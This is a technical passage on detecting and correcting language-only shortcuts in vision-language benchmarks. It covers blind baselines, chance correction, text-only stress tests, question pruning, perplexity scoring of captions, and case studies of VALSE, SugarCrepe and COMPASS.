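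Refusals and empty replies can distort the score with the image too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions in the table even with the image, which Han and colleagues attribute to safety filters. It was right on 56% of the 616 it answered. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without an image and 38% of those with one. Counting the empty replies as wrong makes the model look ignorant. Leaving them out would leave only 805 of about 4,750 questions to compare, and there is no reason to think those 805 are typical.

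### Subtracting what guessing would earn

Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right with the images and 50% without. The raw ratio is 50/70, or 0.71, which sounds as though the text supplied 71% of the model's ability. But a model that knew nothing would still get 25%. With S for the sighted accuracy, B for the blind accuracy and c for chance, the corrected ratio is

$$\frac{B-c}{S-c} = \frac{0.50-0.25}{0.70-0.25} \approx 0.56.$$

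The correction has a simple justification. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)c, so

$$k = \frac{A-c}{1-c}.$$

In the example, the model's accuracy after correcting for guessing is 60% with the images and 33% without them, and their ratio is again 0.56. If the questions were yes/no, the same raw accuracies of 70% and 50% would still give a raw ratio of 0.71, but the corrected ratio would be zero. The VQA-RAD questions that Asadi and colleagues used were all yes/no, so lucky guesses probably account for part of the high ratios on the medical benchmarks.

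*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) uses differences instead of ratios. It defines the blind gap as B − c, which is 25 points in the example, and the visual gain as S − B, which is 20 points. A benchmark with a large blind gap and a small visual gain is a poor test of whether models use the image. If both are large, the benchmark mixes questions that need the image with questions that don't.

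The choice of c matters as much as the formula. Uniform guessing is the lowest reasonable baseline, because some answers are more common than others. For example, VSI-Bench asks about the sizes, positions and numbers of objects in videos of rooms. More than half of its counting questions have an answer of three or fewer, so a program that always answers "2" does well on them. Giving the most frequent answer scores 34.0% over the whole benchmark, whereas LLaVA-Video-7B, the model that Brown and colleagues tested, scored only 25.9% without the videos.

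The text of VSI-Bench gives away more than the model's blind score of 25.9% suggests, since the baseline, a rule that involves no understanding, scores 34.0%. A model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark doesn't know which answers it favours, so a low blind score is weak evidence of what a trained model could learn. The corrected ratio is also unreliable here. With the videos, the model scores 36.7%, only 2.7 points above the baseline, and dividing by so small a number gives a ratio of −3. In such cases it is better to publish the sighted score, the blind score and the baseline separately.

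### Asking a text-only model

Testers can check the tested model's blind score against that of a text-only language model. A text-only model has never learnt to expect an image, and testers can choose one released before the benchmark, so that it cannot have memorised the questions.

Korkut and colleagues compared text-only and multimodal models on MM-AU, a benchmark of dashcam videos of traffic accidents. Every item asks what caused the accident and offers five answers, so all the useful text is in the options. Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model, scored 51.5%. The best of the four multimodal models scored 50.9% with the video. All four did better without the video, by an average of 4.6 points. The accuracy of one of them fell when the researchers increased the number of frames from 8 to 64, and fell again at 256.

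On MM-AU, however, the multimodal model InternVL3.5-8B was a stronger blind test than the text-only model, scoring 60.3% without the video. Text-only models tend to be stronger blind tests but are not always, so it is worth running both kinds.

Testing a text-only model reveals much more if the model first gets some training. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of four-option questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a private test set, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison. It also beat the average score of a group of radiologists by more than 10%.

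The untrained version of the model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learnt from the training questions which answers tend to be right. The radiologists had presumably not studied 100,000 questions of the same kind, and they were trying to read the X-rays. The result is evidence about how the questions were written, not about whether a small language model can do a radiologist's job. Even without special training, the five models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* averaged 61% on ReXVQA without the X-rays and 74% with them.

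### Training on the test set

ReXVQA came with a large training set, but many benchmarks have none. A separate training set can also lack patterns that arose by accident when the builders sampled and filtered the test questions. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test set itself, a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test.

To cross-validate, the tester divides the questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and has it answer the fifth. After five rounds, every question has an answer from a model that never trained on it. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and trained only a small set of added parameters, which took about 20 minutes per benchmark on four processors. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, before and after training.

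| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1 | 73.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0 | 56.4 |
| MMMU | 34.9 | 43.5 |
| Video-MME | 35.3 | 41.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use questions built from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. In CV-Bench's questions about depth, "keyboard" and "clothes" are correct whenever they are options. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear, the clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include one. People or language models wrote the questions in MMMU and Video-MME one by one, which leaves fewer patterns to learn.

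The trained language model shows how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, but not which features of the text make this possible. To identify those features, Brown and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it features such as the objects named in the question. It scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly above the language model, and 43.5% on VSI-Bench. On the questions about object size, a single feature, the average size of that kind of object, accounted for nearly all of its predictions. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a guess of 90 cm will usually be close. A benchmark builder can remove the dishwashers or add some of unusual size. However, someone has to design the features by hand, which is impractical when the questions don't follow templates.

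A developer who never trains on the test answers will still teach the model these patterns by training on similar data. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its accuracy with the videos rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, which on its own would suggest that the model had become much better at judging space. But its accuracy without the videos rose nearly as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%.

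Cross-validation can also overstate the problem. If questions about the same room fall into different parts, the model may learn facts about that room from one question and use them to answer another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* avoids this kind of leak between its training and test data by keeping questions that share an image or wording together. The same precaution would make the Test-set Stress-Test stricter.

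### Comparing the two runs question by question

Success without the image proves that the text can give the answer away, but not that a model with the full input got its answer that way. Srikanth and Rudinger found the same limitation with text-only tasks. A model given an image of a keyboard on a desk can answer from the image without using a pattern involving keyboards. Overall scores cannot show which it used, but the answers to individual questions help.

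The model in the earlier example had 70% sighted and 50% blind accuracy. The questions it got right both times don't show whether it used the image, since looking and guessing led to the same answer. The half it got wrong in the blind run is more informative. Sighted accuracy on that half could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. At 40%, the sighted model keeps every correct answer from the blind run and corrects only two in five of its mistakes. At 100%, it corrects every mistake, and all its errors are on questions it got right without the image.

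The published figures for GPT-5.1 allow a rough version of this comparison. Asadi and colleagues separated out the questions that none of three models had answered correctly without images. With images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, compared with about 79% of the rest. On MicroVQA, it answered 15.4% of them correctly, compared with about 75% of the rest. The MMMU-Pro result suggests that the model uses the images, while the MicroVQA result is what we would expect if it mostly gave the same answers with or without them.

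A less damning explanation for MicroVQA is that those questions are harder, or that some have mistakes in the answer key. The wrong answers can help to decide between this explanation and reliance on the text. When both runs get a five-option question wrong, unrelated errors spread evenly over the four wrong options would match about a quarter of the time. Much more frequent agreement would suggest that the text was driving the answers given with the image, but it wouldn't prove it, because a tempting wrong option can attract a model whether or not it is looking at the image. To settle the question, the tester has to change the image, for example by blurring it or swapping it for another, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

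Where the developer exposes probabilities, a finer comparison is possible. For each question q, Korkut and colleagues compute

$$\Delta(q) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{video}, q) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid q).$$

A value near zero means the video made little or no difference to the model's confidence in the correct answer, even if the model answered correctly both with and without the video. A negative value means the video lowered that confidence.

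### Removing the exposed questions

Once the tester knows which questions the text gives away, the obvious step is to remove them. The Test-set Stress-Test supplies a bias score for each question, s(x), which is the probability that the text-only model gave to the correct answer when that question was in the part held back. Brown and colleagues use these scores in a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning:

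1. Compute s(x) for every question still in the benchmark.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise remove a small batch of questions, guided by their scores.
4. Repeat until nothing exceeds the threshold or the number of removals reaches a fixed limit.

The first step has to be repeated because each removal changes the statistics of the remaining questions. If "2" is the most common answer and the tester deletes enough questions with that answer, "3" may become the best guess, and the old scores would not reflect that change.

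Brown and colleagues applied the procedure to VSI-Bench, using scores from the random forest, and cut it from 3,056 questions to 2,119. Counting questions lost the largest share, 37%. For LLaVA-Video-7B without extra training, the gap between sighted and blind accuracy barely changed, from 10.8 points to 11.0. For the version trained on the 10,000 similar questions, it grew from 12.4 points to 16.6. The pruning therefore made learnt patterns less useful, as intended, but many still helped. Training raised blind accuracy on the pruned benchmark by 11.7 points, about two-thirds of the 17.4 points it added to sighted accuracy.

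Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler filter called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the benchmark without images. The tester removes each question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with images. An optional step also removes questions that a trained text-only model can answer. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and without the optional step, the filter removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA. The ranking of the three models changed on two of the benchmarks.

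Those removal rates look alarming, but luck explains much of them. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%.$$

B-Clean would therefore delete more than half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues to the answers. With five options, as in MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the figure is 49%. The problem gets worse with more models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applied the same rule with five models and flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. With uniform guessing, the rule would have flagged 69.9%, so the count is not evidence of a shortcut. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions other than yes/no questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

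Iterative Bias Pruning is less affected by luck because it uses a probability rather than a single answer. If the text-only model gives four options equal probability, the question scores 0.25 and is unlikely to be removed. The result also doesn't depend on which models are compared, whereas a B-Clean set is valid only for the models used to build it, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. However, B-Clean needs no training and catches questions that the tested models have memorised, which a text-only model trained on the benchmark's own patterns may miss.

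Both methods leave a disproportionate number of questions whose most likely answer is wrong, so a model with the usual expectations can score below chance without the image. Counterbalancing penalises a strong preference in a similar way. A pruned benchmark tests more strictly than the original whether a model uses the image, but its scores no longer estimate how often the model is right on ordinary pictures.

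Korkut and colleagues try to avoid discarding questions on which the video helps. They give each question a score that is higher when text-only models answer it correctly and confidently, then subtract the average Δ(q) over multimodal models, rescaled for the number of options. Keeping only the low-scoring questions cut MM-AU from 2,453 questions to 836. They checked the result with LLaVA-OneVision, which they had not used for filtering. Its blind gap fell from 25.7 points to 10.4, and its visual gain rose from −0.2 to 7.4.

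They also report that the same model's visual gain was −19.9 points on the questions B-Clean kept, and conclude that B-Clean removes questions where the video is useful. But their other figures for those questions imply a positive gain. They give the model's accuracy with video as 23.5% and its blind gap as −5.0. Chance is 20%, so its blind accuracy must have been 15.0% and its visual gain +8.6. On a second benchmark, the same calculation gives +30.6, but they report −10.7. One of the numbers in each set is wrong, so the comparison cannot show which filter is better.

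### Questions that need knowledge

A high blind score is not always a defect. MedXpertQA-MM tests medical expertise, and a doctor who reads a scan also uses the patient's history and knows which diseases are common. A model that does the same is reasoning well. Removing every question on which this knowledge helps would leave a benchmark made up largely of misleading histories and rare diseases, unlike the cases doctors see.

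Brown and colleagues define a shortcut relative to what the benchmark is meant to measure. By that definition, a model's score without the images doesn't count against a medical exam as long as nobody presents the score with the images as a measure of how well the model reads scans. A benchmark designer who wants to test both medical knowledge and scan reading can write questions that require the knowledge but can't be answered with it alone. For example, two patients could have the same history but different scans, so that the correct diagnosis changes with the image.

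Comparing models of different sizes shows roughly how much of a blind score comes from general knowledge. Brown and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision. On MMMU, a larger language model improved accuracy more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model made almost no difference without the videos, while adding the videos helped a lot. VSI-Bench therefore looked safe until they trained a model on its text, which revealed patterns in the test. A benchmark can pass a check for reliance on general knowledge and still fail one for patterns in the test, or the reverse.

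A small difference between scores with and without images can also reflect the limits of the models tested rather than a flaw in the benchmark. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, five models averaged 41% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 43% with them. In the study by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and 77.8% with them. The set-ups differ, since the first study cut off long answers, but the images evidently contain information that the questions call for, which weaker or more restricted models failed to extract. A benchmark's builder should run the test with the strongest model available before blaming the benchmark for a small visual gain.

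## Measuring how plausible the sentences are without the image

A test of CLIP without the image has to start from the captions, and a language model trained on text can score how natural each one is. The score depends on the language model and on how the tester handles sentences of different lengths, which is why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same benchmark.

### Log-likelihood, perplexity and length

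Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a sentence W with n tokens is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\log P(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The sum is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the sentence. Perplexity uses the average per token instead of the total:

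$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(W)\right).$$

A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. *SLING* (2022), a test of Chinese grammar and meaning, treats the sentence with the lower perplexity in each minimal pair as the one the language model favours.

Total and average log-likelihood can rank two captions differently. For example, suppose a six-token caption has a total of −12.0 and an eight-token caption has a total of −14.4. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average per token (−1.8 compared with −2.0).

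| | Tokens | Total | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caption | 6 | −12.0 | −2.0 | 7.4 |
| Second caption | 8 | −14.4 | −1.8 | 6.0 |

The first caption is about 11 times as likely as the second by the total (e to the power 2.4), but the second is more plausible by perplexity. Both calculations are correct. The total measures how likely the exact sentence is, so every extra token lowers it. The average measures how predictable the text is from one token to the next, so adding a few easily predicted words can improve a caption's score.

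Even pairs that look well matched can have this problem. "A man is wearing a hat" has one more word than "A man is wearing glasses". The extra "a" lowers the hat sentence's total score, while the average spreads the surprise of "hat" over more tokens. If the total and the average rank the sentences differently, the tester should report both results, because the verdict then depends on length.

### Scoring a sentence with a masked model

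BERT works differently from GPT-2. It learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, so it has no left-to-right probabilities to add up. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, hide each token in turn, ask the model to predict it from all the others, and add the logarithms of the probabilities. Writing W without its t-th token as W∖t, the pseudo-log-likelihood and pseudo-perplexity are

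$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPPL}(W) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{PLL}(W)\right).$$

The "pseudo" matters, because the sum is not the logarithm of the sentence's probability. A sentence of two words, x and y, makes the difference clear. Let a be the strength of their association, log [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))]. Then

$$\log P(x,y) = \log P(x) + \log P(y) + a, \qquad \mathrm{PLL}(x,y) = \log P(x) + \log P(y) + 2a.$$

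The masked score counts the association between two words twice, once from each side, but counts the rarity of each word only once. This is no disadvantage when the concern is that "man" and "hat" often occur together. On a large set of sentence pairs that test grammar, masked models chose the acceptable sentence up to 3.9 percentage points more often than GPT-2 did. But a tester can't compare a pseudo-perplexity from BERT with a perplexity from GPT-2. Salazar and colleagues add that even scores from two masked models are comparable only if the models split words into the same tokens, although dividing by the number of words instead of tokens reduces the problem.

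Splitting words causes a further error. BERT breaks "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only "so" is hidden, BERT can easily guess it from the rest of the word, so a rare word gets a high score even in a sentence where it is surprising. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this error can be large enough to reverse the expected effect of length. On a set of short sentences in which BERT split about a fifth of the words, the original method tended to give better scores to sentences with more tokens. They fix this by also hiding the later pieces of a word when predicting an earlier one. On the grammar pairs, this changed the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The correction therefore matters most when one sentence of a pair contains a rare word and the other doesn't.

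*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) compared log-likelihoods with prompting a model to judge plausibility. Log-likelihoods were more reliable, even in models trained to follow instructions, while prompting gave inconsistent and often poor results. A tester whose preferred chatbot does not expose probabilities is therefore better off using an open model that does than asking the chatbot which caption is more plausible.

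### General text or captions?

A general language model learns from sources such as books and web pages, where sentences like "A man is holding a camera" are uncommon, whereas a vision-and-language model learns its language priors mostly from captions. To estimate those priors, Nikolaus and colleagues further trained a standard BERT model for three passes over the text of Conceptual Captions, a collection of images and captions gathered from web pages. They also used this collection to word their test sentences. When two constructions would both work, such as "a man wearing glasses" and "a man with glasses", they chose the one that was more frequent in the collection.

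Work on speech recognition supports this kind of tuning. Salazar and colleagues used language models to choose among candidate transcripts of audiobooks. With an ordinary BERT model, 5.14% of the words in the clearer recordings were transcribed wrongly. Further training on text from the same domain reduced this to 4.58%. A BERT model trained only on the 4 gigabytes of in-domain text had an error rate of 4.79%, compared with 5.05% for a larger model trained on 160 gigabytes of general text.

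But captions also differ between training sets. ViLBERT's only image-text training data was Conceptual Captions, so a BERT model tuned on that collection should approximate ViLBERT's language prior fairly well. LXMERT was trained on far fewer images with more detailed descriptions, and CLIP's training captions are not public, so the tuned BERT is only a rough substitute for their priors. If its perplexities are unrelated to a model's margins, the model may have no language prior, or it may have one that differs from the tuned BERT's.

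A tester should therefore try several language models, including at least one general model, one tuned on captions and, where possible, the text side of the model under test. These models can make different mistakes, so the tester should judge the benchmark by the one that performs best without the image. The published audits show how much the result can depend on which language model is used.

### VALSE and its perplexity check

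In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) tested whether models connect features of language, such as plurals, numbers and prepositions, to an image. Each item pairs a true caption with a false one that differs in a word or phrase. They expected that changing captions automatically would produce odd sentences, such as "a man stands under a chair", and called this plausibility bias. To reduce it, they had language models suggest the replacement verbs and prepositions. For plurals and prepositions, they also discarded ungrammatical captions.

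They then checked the finished items with GPT-1 and GPT-2, counting how often the true caption had the lower perplexity. The table compares these percentages with the best result among five vision-and-language models. Guessing gives 50%.

| What the false caption changes | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | Best model with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | 77.2 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Who does what to whom | 72.2 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
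| Action | 65.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Number, with small numbers always false | 69.5 | 45.3 | 77.3 |
| Whether something is present | 61.8 | 58.0 | 95.6 |
| Singular or plural | 53.1 | 51.9 | 72.4 |

A model that has never seen an image outperforms every vision-and-language model on the first two tests. Swapping the participants produces sentences such as "A ball throws a tennis player", which a model can reject without the image. Language models suggested the false prepositions, but these were still less natural than the originals, perhaps because a person wrote the original with a real scene in mind, whereas a language model had to find another preposition that fitted the gap.

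The counting test in the fourth row best shows why it helps to use more than one language model. In all 691 items, the true number is at least four and the false one is between zero and three. Parcalabescu and colleagues designed it this way to catch models that favour small numbers because small numbers are common. With that many items, a guesser's score would typically vary by about two points. GPT-1 scores 69.5%, far above chance, so the text alone helps identify the true sentence. Someone who ran only the newer GPT-2 would have been reassured by its 45.3% and missed this flaw.

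### SugarCrepe's repair

Two years later, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, found the same problem in the main benchmarks for compositional understanding, the ability to tell how the things in a caption fit together. Programs had written the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues scored the captions with Vera, a model that estimates whether a statement makes sense, and with a grammar checker. On nine of ten tasks, one of these text-only tools beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

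The repair had three stages. First, ChatGPT rewrote true captions into false ones, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. Where a program had turned "Two adult bears play fight in the water" into a fight in the soda, ChatGPT gave "A flock of ducks play fight in the water". People then removed any rewritten captions that were true of the image after all. In the last stage, a program balanced the remaining items:

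1. For each item, subtract the false caption's plausibility score from the true caption's, and do the same with the grammar scores.
2. Place the item on a square grid, with the plausibility difference along one side and the grammar difference along the other.
3. Pair each cell with its mirror image, where both differences have the opposite sign.
4. Remove items at random from the fuller cell of each pair until both hold the same number.

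Suppose one cell holds 300 items in which the true caption leads on both scores, and the mirror cell holds 120 in which it trails by as much. The program keeps 120 from each, so choosing the higher-scoring caption is right exactly half the time. Vera scores 49–50% on each part of the finished benchmark, and the grammar checker scores 50%. These figures confirm that the balancing worked, but the procedure guarantees them for these two tools, so they are not independent evidence that the captions are free of bias.

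One training method helped much less on the repaired benchmark, SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP to reject false captions in which a program had replaced a word. On test items written by the same kind of program, this version scored 94.5%, against 77.1% for CLIP after ordinary further training on captions. On SugarCrepe's replacement items, the scores were 88.3% and 84.8%. Most of the apparent progress probably came from learning to recognise sentences written by the program.

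### Seventeen benchmarks, and what a filter misses

In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (June 2025), Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues surveyed 17 such benchmarks, including VALSE and SugarCrepe. They scored the captions of 12 with the language model LLaMA 2 and examined three in more detail. For those three, they also trained captioning models on image-text data from the web, some with the images and some on the captions alone. They trained some of these models further on COCO, a large set of photographs with human-written captions, from which SugarCrepe takes its true captions. None of the text-only models saw images at test time.

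The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Its caption models were trained with images, and Udandarao and colleagues scored them by the average per token.

| Model | SugarCrepe | VALSE | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the image | 72.9 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA 2, total | 70.9 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| LLaMA 2, average per token | 52.5 | 65.4 | 58.3 |
| Caption model | 79.0 | 60.7 | 79.2 |
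| Caption model tuned on COCO | 82.4 | 62.5 | 78.3 |

On each benchmark, at least one model that doesn't see the images scores higher than CLIP, which does. Among these blind models, the caption models do best on SugarCrepe and VL-Checklist, and LLaMA 2 does best on VALSE. Tuning on COCO improves scores on two benchmarks and slightly lowers them on the third.

Much of the trouble with SugarCrepe comes from caption length. In two of its seven categories, the false caption is the true one with something added, such as a flower in the hand of a man kissing the top of a woman's head. A rule that picks the shorter caption would get these two categories right and could guess on the other five, for an average of about 64%. LLaMA 2 behaves much like this rule when it picks the caption with the higher total log-probability. Where the false caption adds an object, it gets 92.0% right by the total but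 only 16.3% by the average per token, presumably because the added words are easy to predict. Even the 16.3% shows that the captions can be told apart without the image, since reversing each choice would give 83.7%.

Without these two categories, the gap between LLaMA 2's total and average scores shrinks from 18.4 points to 2.3, and the best caption model's lead over CLIP shrinks from 9.5 points to 2.9. Added phrases therefore account for most of CLIP's overall deficit. On the rest of the benchmark, a model that sees no images still does about as well as CLIP.

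Length can't fully explain the caption models' results, because they score 97–99% on the added phrases even by the average per token, which gave misleading results for LLaMA 2. The caption models have evidently learnt that captions of this kind seldom include such phrases, which a general model has had less opportunity to learn.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested the grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used as a filter. It scored 52.7%, close to chance. Two related models from the same software collection scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and Flan-T5, a general language model from another family, scored 79.5%. Where the false caption adds an object, the grammar checker scored 46.2% and Flan-T5 97.2%. Balancing the captions on grammar and plausibility did not balance their length, because a longer caption can be just as grammatical and plausible. Passing one filter shows only that the filter,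 and models that score captions similarly, cannot solve the benchmark from the captions alone.

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), however, reports that Flan-T5 scored 50.0% on SugarCrepe, no better than chance. The paper averaged over tokens, and Flan-T5 scored 40.9% on the added phrases, so a different treatment of length probably explains much of the disagreement with the result above. The paper also tested BLIP, a vision-and-language model that can write captions, with random noise in place of each picture. BLIP still scored 74.6%, so its own language prior was a much stronger guide to the answers than the separate language models used for the check.

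Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking the true and false captions from the same source, for example by having people write both. They also recommend offering several false captions and scoring images and captions in groups. Counterbalancing meets the first recommendation exactly, whichever language model the tester uses.

However, they summarise each benchmark by the average difference in log-likelihood between true and false captions, which can hide how often the true caption is likelier. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the true caption's log-likelihood is higher by 1 in 90 and lower by 9 in the other 10. The average difference is zero, but choosing the likelier caption gets 90% right, so the share of correct choices is the better figure to look at first.

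### Auditing the hardest false caption

The study by Gandhi and colleagues that compared whole captions with their separate claims includes a more recent audit. Its test set, COMPASS, is too large for people to check every caption, so the study relies on perplexity measured with GPT-2. In one part of the set, each true caption has four false versions, and a model must rank the true one above all four. For each true caption, Gandhi and colleagues picked the false version with the closest perplexity, which they call the hardest negative. They reasoned that a text-only model must rank the true caption above this version too, so perplexity can't solve the task if it can't separate the two.

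They measured the separation with the rank-biserial correlation. This statistic compares every true caption with every false one, including captions from different images. It is the share of pairs in which the false caption has the higher perplexity minus the share in which the true one does, so zero means that neither group tends to be higher. The correlation was 0.06 to 0.10 for false objects and attributes, which is negligible by the usual conventions, and about 0.26 for false relations such as prepositions, which is small.

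A text-only model could still succeed when the correlation is small, because the statistic ignores which captions belong together. Suppose four true captions have perplexities of 20, 40, 80 and 160, and their false versions are each 5% higher, at 21, 42, 84 and 168. The false caption is higher in 10 of the 16 possible pairings and lower in 6, so the correlation is (10 − 6)/16, or 0.25. That counts as a small effect and is close to the result for relations. Yet choosing the caption with the lower perplexity within each matched pair gives the right answer all four times. The large variation in perplexity between captions on different subjects hides the small but consistent difference within each pair.

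The false caption closest in perplexity to the true one also may not be the hardest to reject. Suppose the true caption has a perplexity of 50 and the false ones have 30, 51, 80 and 90. A text-only model would reject the closest, at 51, but still get the item wrong by choosing the one at 30. The audit could therefore overstate or understate how well a text-only model can do on the benchmark.

One language model is not enough for this purpose. GPT-2 failed to detect the flaw in VALSE's counting test, and a model tuned on captions might well detect regularities in COMPASS that GPT-2 does not. A more direct audit would have several language models pick the most plausible of the five captions and report how often each model is right, with chance at 20%. Gandhi and colleagues preferred a statistic that doesn't depend on the task's format, but the format determines how much a shortcut can raise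 a model's score.

They also set aside the short captions that make a single claim, such as "There is a sofa in the image". They point out that perplexity in such short sentences mostly reflects how common the changed word is, so they consider the result uninformative. But a vision-and-language model may also favour common words. If the true words are more common than their replacements, such a model would do better on the short captions for a reason unrelated to the picture, and the measured drop in performance from combining claims would be too large.

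### Correcting a model's score for its language prior

So far, the plausibility of a sentence has served to judge the benchmark. It can also serve to correct the scores of the model under test, provided that the model can write captions and its developer exposes probabilities. Such a model gives the probability of a sentence S given an image I. Lin and colleagues divide this by the sentence's own probability, raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

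$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{P(S \mid I)}{P(S)^{\alpha}}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Assume that images of a given scene look the same in training and in the test, while the captions may differ in how common they are. Then

$$P_{\text{test}}(S \mid I) \propto P_{\text{train}}(S \mid I)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(S)}{P_{\text{train}}(S)}.$$

If each caption is as common in the test as it was in training, the fraction equals 1, so no correction is needed and α is 0. If every caption is equally likely to be correct in the test, the training prior must be removed entirely, so α is 1. Values between 0 and 1 represent a mixture of these two cases. With α = 1, the score measures how much the image raises the probability of the sentence, however likely the sentence was without it.

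To estimate P(S), Lin and colleagues show the model images of random noise and average the probabilities it gives the sentence. On Winoground, where the captions in each pair contain identical words, three noise images worked slightly better than 1,000 real ones from the training data. Noise worked less well for finding the right caption among thousands for COCO photographs. Fully corrected accuracy on that task was 24.4% with three noise images, compared with 46.2% with an average over the test photographs.

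The effect on a choice is easiest to see in logarithms. Take a photograph of a man in glasses beside a woman in a hat, and suppose that the model gives these invented values:

| Sentence | log P(S∣I) | log P(S) | Corrected, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is wearing glasses (true) | −9.0 | −13.0 | 4.0 |
| A man is wearing a hat (false) | −8.0 | −10.0 | 2.0 |

Without the correction, the model wrongly picks the hat sentence. That sentence was already much more likely than the glasses sentence before the photograph was added, and the photograph shifted the model towards the glasses sentence. The corrected margin is −1 + 3α, so the model picks correctly once α exceeds one third.

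In effect, the correction subtracts an estimate of β from the margin, where β is the model's fixed preference between the two sentences. It needs only one photograph, unlike the score that Zhu and colleagues propose.

Too large a correction can also make a right choice wrong. In the second photograph of the pair, the man wears the hat and the woman wears conspicuous glasses. Suppose the model scores the hat sentence −6.5 and the glasses sentence −8.5. The uncorrected choice is right, with a margin of 2. The corrected margin is 2 − 3α, which is negative when α exceeds two thirds. The model gets only the second photograph right with α = 0, only the first with α = 1, and both with α = 0.5.

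BLIP's results on Winoground follow this pattern. Its text score was 27.5% without the correction and 33.7% with α = 1. Lin and colleagues also tuned α on a random half of the examples and measured the score on the other half. Over ten random splits, the score averaged 36.6%, with α around 0.86. Without the correction, BLIP is also biased towards common captions on samples of its own training data, where the formula implies that no correction should be necessary. Among 1,000 training pairs, BLIP found the right caption for 37.1% of images without the correction and 71.7% with α = 1.

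### Choosing α

A tester who tries many values of α on the test set and reports the best score has used the answers to choose α, which can inflate the score. In the example of the two photographs, the model gets one item right at either α = 0 or α = 1, but choosing α this way would give it both. The inflation may be slight with a single α and hundreds of items. On Winoground, BLIP's best score with α chosen on the test set was about 36.4%, no higher than with α chosen on the held-out half. The risk is greater when the test is small or when each category or model has its own α.

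A more serious problem is that the best α depends on how the benchmark's builders wrote the false captions. If the false captions are implausible, the language prior helps, and tuning will keep it. The clearest case is the part of the ARO benchmark that makes false captions by shuffling the words of photograph captions, as in "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads". BLIP, choosing among five captions, scored 99.5% uncorrected and 44.5% with α = 1. Tuning α brought the score back to 99.5%. But BLIP also scored 99.1% with noise in place of the images, so the tuned score is hardly evidence that it used them.

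Choosing α on a held-out half does not solve this, because both halves contain the same kind of false captions. It only protects against fitting α to chance features of the sample.

The SugarCrepe results are harder to interpret. BLIP averaged 91.8% uncorrected, about 85% with α = 1, and 95.0% with a tuned α. The drop at α = 1 could mean that the prior had been raising the uncorrected score, as the blind score of 74.6% suggests. It could also mean that the full correction is too strong, since dividing by a very small probability tends to inflate the scores of rare sentences. Lin and colleagues list SugarCrepe as a benchmark where removing the prior helps, but their figures support only a partial correction.

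For a test of grounding, the tester should therefore fix α in advance and publish the results for α = 0 and α = 1 alongside any tuned value. Tuning is least risky on a counterbalanced set, where the language prior alone cannot raise the score. The tester then has to keep both halves of each pair together in either the tuning set or the test set, because otherwise the same two sentences will appear in both.

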